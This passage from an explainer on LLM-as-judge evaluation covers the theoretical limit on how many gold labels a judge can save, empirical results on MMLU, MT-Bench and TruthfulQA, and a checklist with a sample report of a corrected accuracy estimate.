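For example, suppose a candidate gets 950 of 1,000 answers right and a judge makes 50 errors in grading all 1,000. In the best case, the judge rejects all 50 wrong answers, and its 50 errors are all rejections of right answers. It then rejects 100 answers, half of them wrong, and every answer it accepts is right.

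All the remaining uncertainty is in the 100 rejected answers, half of which are correct, because a gold label is needed to tell which ones. Without the judge, the variance per label is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. With it, the variance is 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. The saving factor is 0.0475 / 0.025 = 1.9, and it approaches 2 as the candidate's accuracy approaches 100%.

Any other mix of errors is worse in this case. If the judge made all 50 errors by accepting wrong answers, it would accept every answer and save nothing, although 95% of its verdicts would still be right. The proof writes r² as a function of the candidate's accuracy, the judge's q0, and the share of the judge's verdicts that are right, then shows that r² is at most one half at every point where it could be largest.

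The condition concerns the accuracy of the judge's verdicts, which can be higher than the accuracy of its own test answers. On a two-way task such as SST-2, a judge that compares each label with its own grades the candidate correctly exactly as often as it labels the sentence correctly. On a four-option question, its verdicts can be right more often than its own answers, as in the earlier example about minerals. The limit also may not apply to a judge that checks answers much better than it produces them. If the judge makes half as many errors as the candidate, the limit rises from 2 to 4.

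Dorner and colleagues then calculated the best possible savings on real data:

- On MMLU, where a verdict was simply a match with the judge's own answer, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below 2.
- On MT-Bench, with GPT-4's prompted verdicts, it came close to 2 for some candidates but never reached it.
- On TruthfulQA, it stayed below 2 even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

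Using the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each answer, instead of a yes or no, raised the savings on MMLU. The savings factor was slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Treating the 57 MMLU subjects separately rarely helped much either. When Claude judged GPT-4, the factor exceeded 2 in only six of them.

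These models are old, but the theorem also applies to new ones. Halving the number of labels is still worthwhile when each one takes an expert an hour. To replace 1,000 labels with 50, an evaluator needs a judge far more reliable than the model being evaluated.

### What to report

A judge's average score is hard to interpret without knowing the judge's name and version, the prompt, the scale, any cut-off, and whether the judge saw the answer key. Fiedler's checklist adds what readers need to assess an estimate of accuracy. A report should state whether the figure is raw or corrected, which correction method was used, how many gold labels the figure rests on, and which candidate's answers those labels came from. It should also give q0, q1 and q0 + q1 − 1, each with a confidence interval, and explain which sources of uncertainty the intervals cover.

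Comparing two candidates requires these error rates for each candidate separately and an interval for the difference between them. If q0 + q1 is close to 1, or differs clearly between the candidates, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of looking for the method with the most favorable result.

For the running example, assuming the tuned method on yes-or-no verdicts, a report could be as short as this:

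The judge (model, version and prompt in the appendix) rated 10,000 of the candidate's answers from 1 to 5 without the answer key. We treated a 5 as accepting the answer and any lower score as rejecting it. The judge accepted 84% of the answers. We labeled another 100 of the candidate's answers, chosen at random, and 80 were right. The judge accepted 76 of the 80 right answers and rejected 12 of the 20 wrong ones. We estimate the candidate's accuracy at 80% (95% interval 74% to 86%) using tuned prediction-powered inference. The interval accounts for sampling of both the labeled and the unlabeled answers.
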